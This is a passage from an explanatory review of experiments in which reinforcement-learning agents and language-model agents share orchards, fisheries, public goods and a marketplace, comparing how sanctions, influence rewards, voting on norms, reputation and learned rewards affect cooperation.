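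Exclusion could preserve the resource, as Hardin expected of private ownership, but it could also increase inequality, which he did not dwell on. When only one of twelve agents could tag, it took over a small territory, drove the others out and kept the apples there growing, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. When all could tag, walled regions with a single entrance made exclusion easier and incomes less equal. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the first agent to learn to defend a territory kept its lead over the rest.

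Recovery also depends on how the agents learn. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the recovery with deep Q-learning, the algorithm that Perolat and colleagues had used, which learns from a store of past experience. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers now use more often, the agents depleted the orchard and never recovered, even after prolonged training and with various settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO learns only from recent play, so once everybody harvests greedily the agents have no examples of abundance to learn from. They did not test this explanation, but the difference between the algorithms is a reason not to treat the three phases as a law of how groups learn.

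### A reward for changing what others do

The year after Perolat and colleagues' paper, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed paying agents for influence. Each agent k receives

reward = α × e + β × c,

where e is what it earns in the game, c measures its influence on the others, and α and β are weights. To work out c, the program compares what another agent j is likely to do, given k's actual action, with what j would do on average across the actions that k might have taken instead:

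c = sum over the other agents j of D( p(j's action | k's action) ‖ p(j's action) ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each possible action, it multiplies the first probability by the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second, then adds up the results.

Suppose a captain on the lake holds back half the time and fishes hard the other half. A neighbour holds back with a probability of 90 percent after seeing the captain hold back, and 10 percent otherwise, which averages 50 percent. When the captain holds back, the influence is

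0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

If the neighbour ignores the captain, the influence is zero.

#### Why influence need not mean restraint

Suppose the neighbour does the reverse, and treats the captain's restraint as a chance to take more fish. The neighbour holds back 10 percent of the time when the captain does and 90 percent otherwise. The captain's influence is again 0.37, because the formula measures the size of the change in behaviour but not its direction. An agent could gain influence by threatening others, if they learned to flee from it.

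A captain who always holds back earns no influence reward, because the captain never does anything else and so nobody's behaviour differs from what it would have been on average. The reward favours agents whose actions are informative, whereas a leader sets an example by being consistent.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that agents may influence one another in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the balance between the two rewards. They argue that an explicit message is safer, because the listener learns only from its own earnings in the game and will ignore messages that do not help it. This protects the listener more than the orchard, since a message that leads a listener to the last few apples helps the listener and harms everyone else. Jaques and colleagues also expect honesty only where the same agents keep meeting, because a liar would lose its listeners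 over time.

#### What the influence reward achieved

They tested the reward on groups of five in two games that later researchers have used many times. In *Harvest*, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby, much as in Perolat and colleagues' orchard. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, so cleaning contributes to a public good. They tried three versions of the reward. In the basic version, the program measured influence by reading the other agents' probabilities directly from their networks. In the second, agents influenced others through messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others by watching them and calculated its own influence, so no agent needed access to another's network.

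| Total reward of the group | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rewarded only for apples | 89 | 485 |
| Agents that dislike unequal rewards (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, each agent predicting the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the purely selfish agents, but the one that did best in Cleanup did worst in Harvest, where it scored below the agents that disliked inequality. Jaques and colleagues reported scores from the best settings they found, with five runs each. They also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent failed to learn to pick apples, because having one fewer picker gave the group a high score. Having fewer pickers also saved the orchard in Perolat and colleagues' study.

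The agents' behaviour suggests that better information accounts for part of the gain. In one of Jaques and colleagues' Cleanup runs, the only agent with the influence reward moved only to go after apples. The others learned that when it moved, there were apples beyond their own field of view, and when it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could tell that none had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues saw similar signalling in Harvest, but they inferred cooperation there from the total reward, which can also rise because agents spread out better. Counting the apples that agents passed up when few were left would measure restraint more directly.

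This differs from the influence that spreads through a village. Fischbacher and colleagues' conditional cooperators gave more because others gave more, at some loss to themselves. The agents that follow an influencer still care only about their own apples, and they respond because they can learn something useful from its movements.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, tagging was not tied to any rule. Later researchers studied agents that need to agree on a convention.

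In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) put 24 agents in a field with 685 berry plants of five colours. Berries ripen faster the more plants share their colour, so the group does best if it replants the whole field in one colour. But replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating, and the agents have different favourite colours. Each earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

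When the agents were split into four equal groups that preferred different colours, they kept overwriting one another's planting and few berries ripened. When they all preferred the same colour, they made more progress, but stopped contributing once about 58 percent of the plants had that colour and left the rest to others. Conventions still spread to agents who preferred other colours. In a population with 11 agents who preferred red and smaller groups who preferred other colours, the group that preferred blue, and later the one that preferred yellow, started planting red.

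Agents in this game could also zap one another, which removed the target for 200 of the 8,000 steps. The shared convention formed more fully when Köster and colleagues disabled zapping, whereas the agents in Perolat and colleagues' study needed tagging to recover. A difference between the resources may explain this apparent conflict, though Köster and colleagues did not test this. Picking can destroy an apple patch, so removing a picker protects it. A berry plant survives when its berry is eaten and ripens again, so removing an agent saves nothing and deprives the group of an agent that could have been planting.

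#### Public sanctions

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, gave agents a reason to zap in line with the group. Every agent can see a record of all occasions on which one agent was close enough to zap another, what the first agent saw, and whether it fired. From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a small network that estimates how likely the group is to disapprove of what it sees. The agent then receives

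- a bonus α if it zaps someone when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50 percent or more,
- a penalty β, twice as large, if it zaps someone when the chance is lower,
- nothing if it does not zap.

The agents therefore learn two things at once, which behaviour brings a zap and whom to zap.

In these games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and may turn grey when it eats, so free riders are usually visible. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap within 50 steps takes away 10 points and removes the target for another 25 steps. Zapping is much closer to a sanction here than in the orchard, because the other agents react to the target's colour and therefore to what it has been doing.

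Vinitsky and colleagues tested the agents in a version of the berry game with three colours and a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow only if the group concentrates on cleaning one kind. In both games, groups with the classifier earned more than groups without it, even after subtracting the losses from zaps. In the berry game, one colour came to cover more than half the field on average. Agents with the classifier zapped about as often as those without it in the berry game and more often in Cleanup, so the gain came from whom they zapped.

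The method reinforces whatever pattern of zapping happens to arise early. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, yet some groups settled on blue, which none preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in other games the method might select only harmful or unfair norms.

Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents that learned from the public record. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier go on learning throughout training, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because once everyone stopped committing an offence, the classifier got no more examples of it and stopped recognising it as one. Vinitsky and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the classifier early in training, so their agents could not revise what they classified as an offence if circumstances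 changed.

The bonus also removes second-order free riding by assumption, because it gives each agent an intrinsic reward for enforcing the group's view. The experiment shows how a group can come to agree on what to punish, but not why anyone would take on the work of punishing.

#### Arbitrary rules

Agents need practice at punishing with the group, and a rule can provide it even if it serves no other purpose. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and several co-authors found that arbitrary rules helped agents learn both to comply and to enforce. They wrote the rule on what counted as an offence by hand instead of letting the agents learn it.

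A fishing village might, for example, forbid red boats. The ban does not protect the fish, but it gives villagers frequent, obvious breaches to notice and respond to, and the habit of responding may carry over to overfishing, which is rarer. Enforcing the ban takes effort, so such a rule is worthwhile only if important breaches are too rare or too hard to see for people to learn from them alone.

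### Comparing sanctions and influence on the same games

The scores cannot be used to judge whether public sanctions or the influence reward works better, because games with similar names have different rules, including different penalties for being zapped.

| Study and game | Agents | What a hit does to the target | What firing takes from the shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues, orchard | 12 | Out of the game for 25 of 1,000 steps | A little time |
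| Jaques and colleagues, Harvest and Cleanup | 5 | Loses 50 points | 1 point |
| Köster and colleagues, berries | 24 | Out of the game for 200 of 8,000 steps | Cannot fire again for 200 steps |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, berries | 16 | Frozen for 25 steps, and loses 10 points if hit again soon | A little time |

Jaques and colleagues' results come closest to a direct comparison of fines and the influence reward. All their agents could fine one another, including the ones rewarded only for apples, which scored 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest. Adding the influence reward raised these scores to as much as 392 and 1,073, so being able to impose a severe fine helped these agents less than the influence reward did. But a selfish agent has little reason to give up a point to fine a free rider, so the comparison tests fines without giving agents a motive to use them well. Vinitsky and colleagues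 gave agents that motive, but they used different games and did not include the influence reward in their comparison.

In the two berry studies, zapping hindered a shared convention when agents zapped for their own ends, and groups did better when they zapped according to a common standard. This parallels Ostrom and colleagues' results for fines with and without talk. The agents without a classifier in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments could also zap, so the results do not show that a group that zaps according to a common standard does better than a group that cannot zap.

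To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would need to train four kinds of group in one game with a stock that can run out, giving them the sanction classifier, the influence reward, both or neither. They would also need to include groups that cannot zap and test more than one learning algorithm, because the choice of algorithm greatly affected the results of Caftory and colleagues.

### Regulation by reward prediction

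In all these experiments the agents still want apples, and other agents or an extra reward pull them towards cooperation. Caftory and colleagues replaced the reward altogether. After each episode of Harvest, a program scores what the whole group did, for example by the total harvest or by how equally the agents shared it. It then compares pairs of episodes. A reward model, which all the agents share, learns to give each step a number such that the better episode has the higher sum. If the sums for two episodes are s₁ and s₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

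e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

Each agent then learns to maximise the predicted reward instead of apples. It never sees the group's score.

With this reward, PPO agents escaped the depletion that persisted when they learned from apples alone. One version of the model, trained on the combined records of all the agents in an episode, learned without being programmed to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one in a full patch, which encourages the restraint that keeps the orchard alive. A version trained on one agent's record at a time did not make this distinction, though its agents did about as well.

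In one version, agents trained only for a large total harvest became steadily less equal. When Caftory and colleagues instead scored agents on the total harvest multiplied by equality, equality stayed high without reducing the total.

The learned reward works much like a charge on harmful harvesting that is higher for the last apple and impossible to evade. It needs no patrols or punishers because it removes the dilemma, so that no agent gains any longer from taking more than the group can sustain. A company that trains every agent in a system could do the same, but a village cannot rewrite what its fishers want, and an outsider's agent still rewarded for apples would face no penalty for taking them. Caftory and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. They tested it in one game, with agents that tended to behave alike and with automatic scores instead of human judgements, which would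 be noisier and less consistent.

### Turn-taking, reputation and human players

Agents can also coordinate without sanctioning or influencing one another. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, simulated up to 64 fishers who could see only their own last effort and income. Some groups also saw a number that was unrelated to the fish and repeated in a fixed cycle, like the day of the week.

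The fishers used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, two fished on the first and third signals and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished all the time, at about 40 percent effort. In a group of two with three signals, each fished on one of the first two, and both rested on the third, perhaps to let the stock recover.

The signal raised total income by 258 percent on average, but that average includes settings in which groups without a signal destroyed the stock. Where fish were plentiful, the gain was below 10 percent. The method also depends on the learning algorithm, because fishers trained with another algorithm instead of PPO never found a sustainable strategy, with or without the signal. Danassis and colleagues took their equations for fish growth from models of commercial fisheries, but chose the growth rate, the price and the zero cost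 of fishing themselves.

Perolat and colleagues noted that their agents' territories resemble those of lobster fishers and of players in laboratory experiments, but they did not fit their model to either. This connection to real fisheries is weak, though stronger than in most of this research. The experiments with the influence reward, public sanctions and reward prediction compared artificial agents only with other artificial agents.

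Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision*, noted that researchers had used Cleanup in many such studies without ever checking it against human players. They had 120 people play it in groups of five. In one condition, each player had a distinct colour, and the screen showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the second, the other players all looked alike, and people could see only their own record. Groups cleaned significantly more and earned more when players were identifiable.

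Hughes and colleagues then trained 120 artificial agents for each condition. The agents earned points for apples and lost some according to how much they cleaned compared with the group:

penalty = α × (shortfall below the average) + β × (excess above the average).

The weight α, which penalizes cleaning less than the average, was between 2.4 and 3.0, and β, which penalizes cleaning more, was between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent with weights in the middle of these ranges loses 10.8 points for cleaning 4 units less than the average and 0.72 for cleaning 4 units more. Hughes and colleagues interpret this as a wish to maintain one's reputation, with a milder dislike of being exploited.

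Like the people, the agents cleaned more when they were identifiable. The design partly explains this match, because an agent that dislikes falling below the average can act on that only if it knows the average, and the agents received corrupted figures in the anonymous condition. It was less predictable that people and agents would also organise the work in the same way. Both took turns cleaning, though they could have divided the river into territories, and groups that took turns more earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover, because a player who sees a cleaner leave the river soon sees the apples dwindle.

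Hughes and colleagues also believe that other models of cooperation in Cleanup, including the influence reward, would not predict the harm from anonymity, since agents in those models do not need to identify one another. If so, the human result counts against those models as accounts of how people cooperate in this game. But they did not run those models in the anonymous condition, and they do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation.

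Their agents also know from the start that cleaning the river counts as contributing, which Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn from who got zapped. The experiment also changed two things at once: anonymous players could not recognise one another, and they lost the display of how much each of the others had cleaned. A third condition that displayed these records without identifying the players would show whether people were protecting their reputations or only needed to see that others were doing their share.

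## Language-model agents given punishment, talk and shared norms

Trained game-playing agents learn what to do from rewards over many episodes, but an agent built on a large language model can start as soon as someone explains the game. The researchers' program sends the model the rules in ordinary words, a record of earlier rounds and a request for a decision. It then reads the decision from the model's text reply, works out what everyone earned and includes the result in the next message. For instance, Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tells each model that it is one of four participants with 20 tokens a round, that every token in the shared pot returns 0.4 to each participant, and that it should end its answer with a number from 0 to 20.

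Researchers run these experiments for two reasons. Some want to know whether the agents can stand in for human subjects, who are slower and more expensive to recruit. To do so, the agents have to react to fines, talk and example as people do. Others expect agents to share budgets, online services and markets on behalf of their users, and want to know what would keep the agents from overusing these resources. If fines make agents contribute less, the agents are poor substitutes for human subjects, but the result is still useful to a company that runs a team of them.

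Most of the models in these experiments are small or have newer successors, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026. The results are therefore better evidence about these models than about language models in general.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Between January and March 2025, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues adapted an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had published in 2006, and reported the work in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first picks one of two groups, then decides how many of 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members. In one group, members can then spend tokens from a separate budget of 20 on one another. Each token spent either gives the target 1 token or takes 3 away. The agents cannot talk,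 and the program changes their names every round so that no agent can track another's record. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishment tokens per reward token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
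| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models and, in most versions, free-rode more. The o1-mini agents gradually left the group with sanctions and stopped contributing. One agent wrote that the other group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation", so keeping every token would earn the most. The medium-effort o3-mini agents always joined the group with sanctions but kept contributing about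 10 tokens, whatever happened.

Unlike people, the agents of every model gave more rewards than punishments. A reward moves one token from one agent to another and leaves the group's total unchanged, whereas a punishment token destroys four. The GPT-4o agents, which hardly ever punished, earned 48.1 tokens a round, more than any other model's agents. The Llama agents contributed 5 tokens more but earned only 46.8. At that level of contribution they should have earned about 51, so punishment seems to have destroyed roughly 4 tokens per agent per round, even though they spent about 17 times as many tokens on rewards as on punishment.

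This experiment shows which agents prefer to have sanctions available, but not whether sanctions made them contribute. Agents chose their own group, so those already inclined to contribute may have gathered in the one with sanctions. Assigning agents to groups at random would separate the effect of sanctions from this self-selection. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ran o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini only once each, and the other models five times.

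Later evidence makes it doubtful that reasoning in general causes free riding. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight (downloadable) models in six games for *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the purely selfish choice. Models that think before answering scored 0.02 higher than the others, but the interval around this estimate runs from −0.07 to 0.11, which allows for a modest effect in either direction. Asking models to reason step by step made no difference, but asking them to consider what the other players were thinking brought them 0.035 closer to the group's optimum. OpenAI's early reasoning models may have free-ridden because of how the company trained them rather than because they reasoned.

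### Punishment that fails to raise contributions

In a June 2026 study, Teo compared games with and without punishment. All the agents came from Qwen 2.5, a family of open-weight models from 2024, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The game follows Herrmann and colleagues' design, in which fixed groups of four play ten rounds. In the version with punishment, an agent sees what the others gave and can assign each of them up to 10 points. Each point takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

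| Model size (billion parameters) | Last-round contribution, no punishment | Last-round contribution, punishment | Change in punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | +0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | +0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | +0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | +0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

In the human data that Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. With the same option, the agents' contributions fell slightly at every model size. The results differ partly because, without punishment, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round while the agents' stayed level or rose, so there was no collapse for punishment to prevent. But the largest model contributed only 8 tokens without punishment, which left plenty of room for improvement, and it contributed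 less with punishment.

The last column of the table shows a possible reason. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, a pattern Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Agents punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next, so revenge does not explain the antisocial punishment. Teo suggests that the models react to whichever contributor stands out, from the first round on. That fits the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the one with 7 billion punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors later.

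Teo also described the same fine in four ways, as a punishment, a deduction, a fee or the assignment of points. The figures in the table come from the "deduction" wording. The 7-billion-parameter model gave 12.6 tokens in the last round when the fine was called a punishment and 16.0 when it was called a fee, which is more than it gave without any fine. The 14-billion-parameter model gave 5.9 tokens under "points" and 10.7 under "punishment". No wording was consistently better, and Teo concludes that the sanction's material cost lowers contributions, not the associations of the word. But for these models, the wording may matter more than whether there is a sanction, since changing the fine's name moved contributions by up to 4.8 tokens, while introducing the fine moved them by at most 2.3.

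#### The SILICA benchmark

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, reached a similar result with SILICA, a set of five games whose results researchers can compare with published human data. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models, including versions of Qwen, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-3, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Nine of them could be compared in the public goods game with and without punishment. In four of those nine, last-round contributions were lower with punishment, by as much as 10.6 points out of 20.

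In the typical model, the agents punished in 97 percent of runs and spent 2.5 points each per round on it. Each point spent removes three more from the target, so this destroys 10 points per agent per round. Full cooperation in this game earns each player only 12 points more than no cooperation, so punishment on that scale would use up nearly all the gain even in a group that contributed everything.

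Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and two models that never punished did not change their contributions. Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way from people. The comparison between models does not establish this, because a model that misunderstands the game might both punish and contribute erratically. Bin Tareaf does not report whom the agents punished. If they punished contributors, as Teo's mid-sized models did, giving less was a sensible response.

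Kumar and colleagues found a similar result for a shared resource. Ten agents, in two teams of five, can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever they leave is tripled and split equally among all ten, so an agent that takes a token gains 1 but loses the 0.3 it would have received by leaving it. In a second version, an agent can also pay 1 token to fine a teammate 2. The models played about 0.05 closer to the selfish extreme when they could fine one another. By contrast, such sanctions cut extraction by 30 to 60 percent in the human experiments that Kumar and colleagues cite. The effect on the models is small, and agents could not fine the other team, which drew on the same pool.

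#### What this means for using agents as human subjects

Agents resemble people most at the start of a game. In SILICA, eight of the eleven models with enough data made first-round contributions close to the human average, but none did in the last round. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same and one contributed less. A simple program that followed the rule of a conditional cooperator cut its contribution from 48 to 7 percent of its points, much closer to what people do.

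The largest of Teo's models answered like a conditional cooperator when asked how much it would give for each possible contribution by the others. At most settings, it added between 0.5 and 0.7 tokens for each extra token from the others, which matches the human range. But when it played the game, its contributions did not decline. It seems to have a human-like rule without the round-by-round adjustment that makes contributions fall in human groups.

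Trivial changes can also alter the results. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in a prisoner's dilemma, changing nothing else, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A researcher using that model to predict how a village would respond to a fine could get different predictions depending on an arbitrary choice such as the order of the options.

More capable models may respond to fines differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, as self-interested players should. Such models might also weigh a fine against the gain from overuse, as deterrence theory assumes, and hold back if the fine is larger. The models in these three studies are mostly too weak to test that prediction.

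### Rules that agents vote for

In all these games, the researchers decided whether sanctions existed. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (May 2026) let the agents write rules themselves. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Six agents played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, trading, or a 40-round public goods game in which a player could spend a token to take 3 from another. Every ten rounds, each agent could propose up to two rules, and the group voted on them without debate. In other runs, the agents received a fixed set of rules that an automated search had found beforehand by testing many sets and keeping those that scored well.

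None of the 30 groups that voted on rules proposed that agents give something up to punish others. The search did find such a rule for the public goods game. It told agents to contribute all 10 tokens, to use one token to punish anyone who had given less, and to announce that they intended to contribute. Groups with these rules earned 74 percent of the best possible income, compared with 56 percent for groups that voted on their own rules and 48 percent for groups without rules.

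Niranjani and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. Yet 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties of some kind, such as smaller shares for low contributors or automatic deductions. The groups did avoid placing the burden of enforcement on individual members. The human communities that Guala described also avoid this, for instance by paying an official, but the agents had no official. Nothing in the simulation carried out the deductions they voted for, so the penalties were only statements of what members should do.

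Agents also had a strong reason not to punish. Every ten rounds, the program removed the agent with the least wealth, so spending tokens on punishment moved an agent closer to elimination.

Punishment also seems unlikely to have produced the better results. The study's appendix defines "conflict" in the public goods game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and reports zero for every run, including those with the punishment rule. The agents therefore seem to have obeyed the instruction to contribute everything, which left nobody to punish. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the instruction alone could have been enough. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would test this.

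Fixed rules can keep agents contributing when it harms the group, a weakness that the agents' own rules share to a lesser degree. Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that each contributed token returned only 0.75 tokens to the whole group, which meant that contributing lowered the group's total income. The agents with fixed rules went on contributing and scored lowest, at 0.477 on a measure that combines income, survival and conflict. Groups without rules scored 0.513, and groups that could see the new returns and vote on rules scored 0.536.

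### Copying, voting and conventions

Agents can also influence one another without sanctions. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues simulated a fishery in which agents decide how much effort to put into fishing. An agent's catch is proportional to its effort and to the remaining stock, and each agent has to eat a fixed amount per round. The agents don't know these formulas and have to learn from what happens. They can punish others at some loss to themselves, see how a few others have fared, and vote each round on a group norm written in ordinary language. A run ends after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish run out or an agent starves.

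Gupta and colleagues removed the comparison with others, the vote or both to find out which influence mattered. They tested three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with 180 runs of each version.

| What agents could do | Average number of rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither see others' results nor vote on a norm | 16.2 |
| See others' results | 17.6 |
| Vote on a norm | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

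The last figure follows from the published averages. Voting on a norm helped a great deal, while seeing how others had fared added almost nothing by itself and seems to have reduced the benefit of voting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied short-term winners, particularly when the program had told them at the start to value a large catch. Copying whoever earns most on a lake carries the same danger. In groups told to value a large catch, agents that could only vote survived 38 rounds on average.

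No version kept the vote and removed only the option to punish, so none tested the vote's influence without sanctions. A group that has agreed on a norm may also punish more sensibly, as people did in the experiments where they could talk before fining one another. A version with the vote but no punishment would separate the vote's own influence from its effect on punishment.

The benefit also depended on the model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups survived 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well with an agreed norm under most conditions, which is further evidence that reasoning models can sustain cooperation. In the full simulation, groups of smaller models that started with altruistic norms sometimes held back too much and starved while the fish stock was still healthy.

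Information about consequences can partly substitute for a norm. Gupta and colleagues recount that agents in the lake simulation by Piatti and colleagues cooperated better when told what would happen if everyone fished more than a certain amount. The message adds no penalty but supplies a calculation that agents sometimes get wrong. One group, for example, agreed to take 10 tons each from a lake that had already shrunk to 80.

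#### How easily agents agree

SILICA includes a purer test of influence, a naming game in which agents gain nothing by deviating from the group. Agents from a group of 24 are paired, and each proposes one of ten names, trying to match its partner. With ten of the twelve models, the group settled on one name in most runs. With six of those ten, it did so at the earliest point the program could detect.

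Bin Tareaf first took this as agreement without negotiation, but all the agents had seen the names in the same order. When each agent saw them in a different order, five of the fast models still settled on one name, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of 50. Copies of the same model tend to pick the same answer, so some of what looks like a norm spreading is a shared bias from training. A company that runs many copies of one model can benefit from this. Agents from different companies may agree less easily, but these experiments did not test that because they did not mix models.

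Bin Tareaf then added agents that always proposed a new name. In a 2018 experiment with people, such a minority changed the group's convention once it reached 21 to 25 percent. With two of the models, the group switched at 20 percent. With five it took 30 or 40 percent, and with two others even 40 percent was not enough. These agents are therefore a poor guide to how large a minority it takes to change a human norm. The results also suggest that a few restrained agents would not easily convert a group of such models, and choosing a name involves no temptation like that of taking more fish from a full lake.

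### Sanctions, reputation and talk in one marketplace

In July 2026, Ng and Shen compared eight arrangements in the same simulation (*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*). Eighteen agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it produces and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of a good it needs. Agents barter with their neighbours, and any agent can accept goods and deliver nothing in return. Every agent is instructed to care only about its own total.

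All eight versions allow private and public messages, and one offers nothing else. In six others, agents can see public reputation scores, sign contracts with penalties, hand a trade to a neutral program that exchanges both sides' goods, cut links to bad partners, file complaints, or pay 1 point to take 3 from someone else. In the eighth, an automatic regulator watches for misconduct. It warns an offender, then fines it 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally suspends it for three rounds. After round 50, the researchers added programs that always cheat, four at first and 16 by the end.

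| Arrangement | Average points per honest agent, rounds 1–50 (no cheating programs) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral program carries out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links to bad partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Paying to sanction others | 189 | 685 |

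Agents that could pay to sanction one another earned 43 percent less than agents that could only talk. Ng and Shen attribute this to second-order free riding, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because a group in which nobody punished would do about as well as one that could only talk. The group with sanctions was already 129 points behind after 50 rounds, before any cheating programs arrived. Its agents must have spent heavily on sanctions or traded less, perhaps because they feared being sanctioned.

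After round 50, the test is also unfair to sanctions, because the added programs follow a fixed instruction to cheat and no fine could deter them. It makes more sense to shut such programs out or make cheating impossible, as the two most successful arrangements do.

The regulator's rising penalties resemble the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in lasting commons. The regulator made no difference while all the agents were honest, but it finished 7 percent ahead of talk alone and produced the most equal incomes. In this market, predictable penalties from a single regulator did better than penalties that any agent could impose on any other. Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small gaps, such as the one between reputation scores and talk, may be due to chance.

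The marketplace has no stock that can run out. The neutral program prevents cheating by holding both sides' goods until the trade is complete. The nearest equivalent for a shared resource would be a device that releases only each user's quota, which is feasible for irrigation water or a shared computing budget but much harder for fish in a lake.

#### Contracts and reputation in other tests

The closest comparison is CoopEval, a benchmark that Tewolde and colleagues published in April 2026. According to Ng and Shen, it tested six families of models in four simpler social dilemmas. Every model defected when no remedy was in place. Of the four remedies tested (repeated play, reputation, contracts and a neutral mediator), contracts and mediation worked best. CoopEval did not include peer fines, so its results don't show how fines compare with social influence.

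Contracts did worse than talk in the marketplace, where using them took several steps. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts available and 12,563 with talk alone. They drew up 4,817 contracts, and 708 of the 3,330 that came due ended in a breach. A remedy that works in a game with a single decision can fail where using it takes too much effort.

CoopEval found that all models defect, whereas the Llama agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment contributed nearly everything. The results are compatible because the Llama agents could reward one another and played repeatedly, but the difference shows why a model's cooperation in one game is a poor basis for general claims.

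Reputation may work better when agents can act on it. Ng and Shen cite a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues in which cooperation in public goods games rose from 19 to 85 percent when agents kept track of reputations and could cut ties with defectors. This combines influence with exclusion, and the marketplace results suggest that exclusion has the larger effect. Agents there that could both see reputation scores and cut links earned 22 percent more than those that could only see the scores.

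### Agents that act for different users

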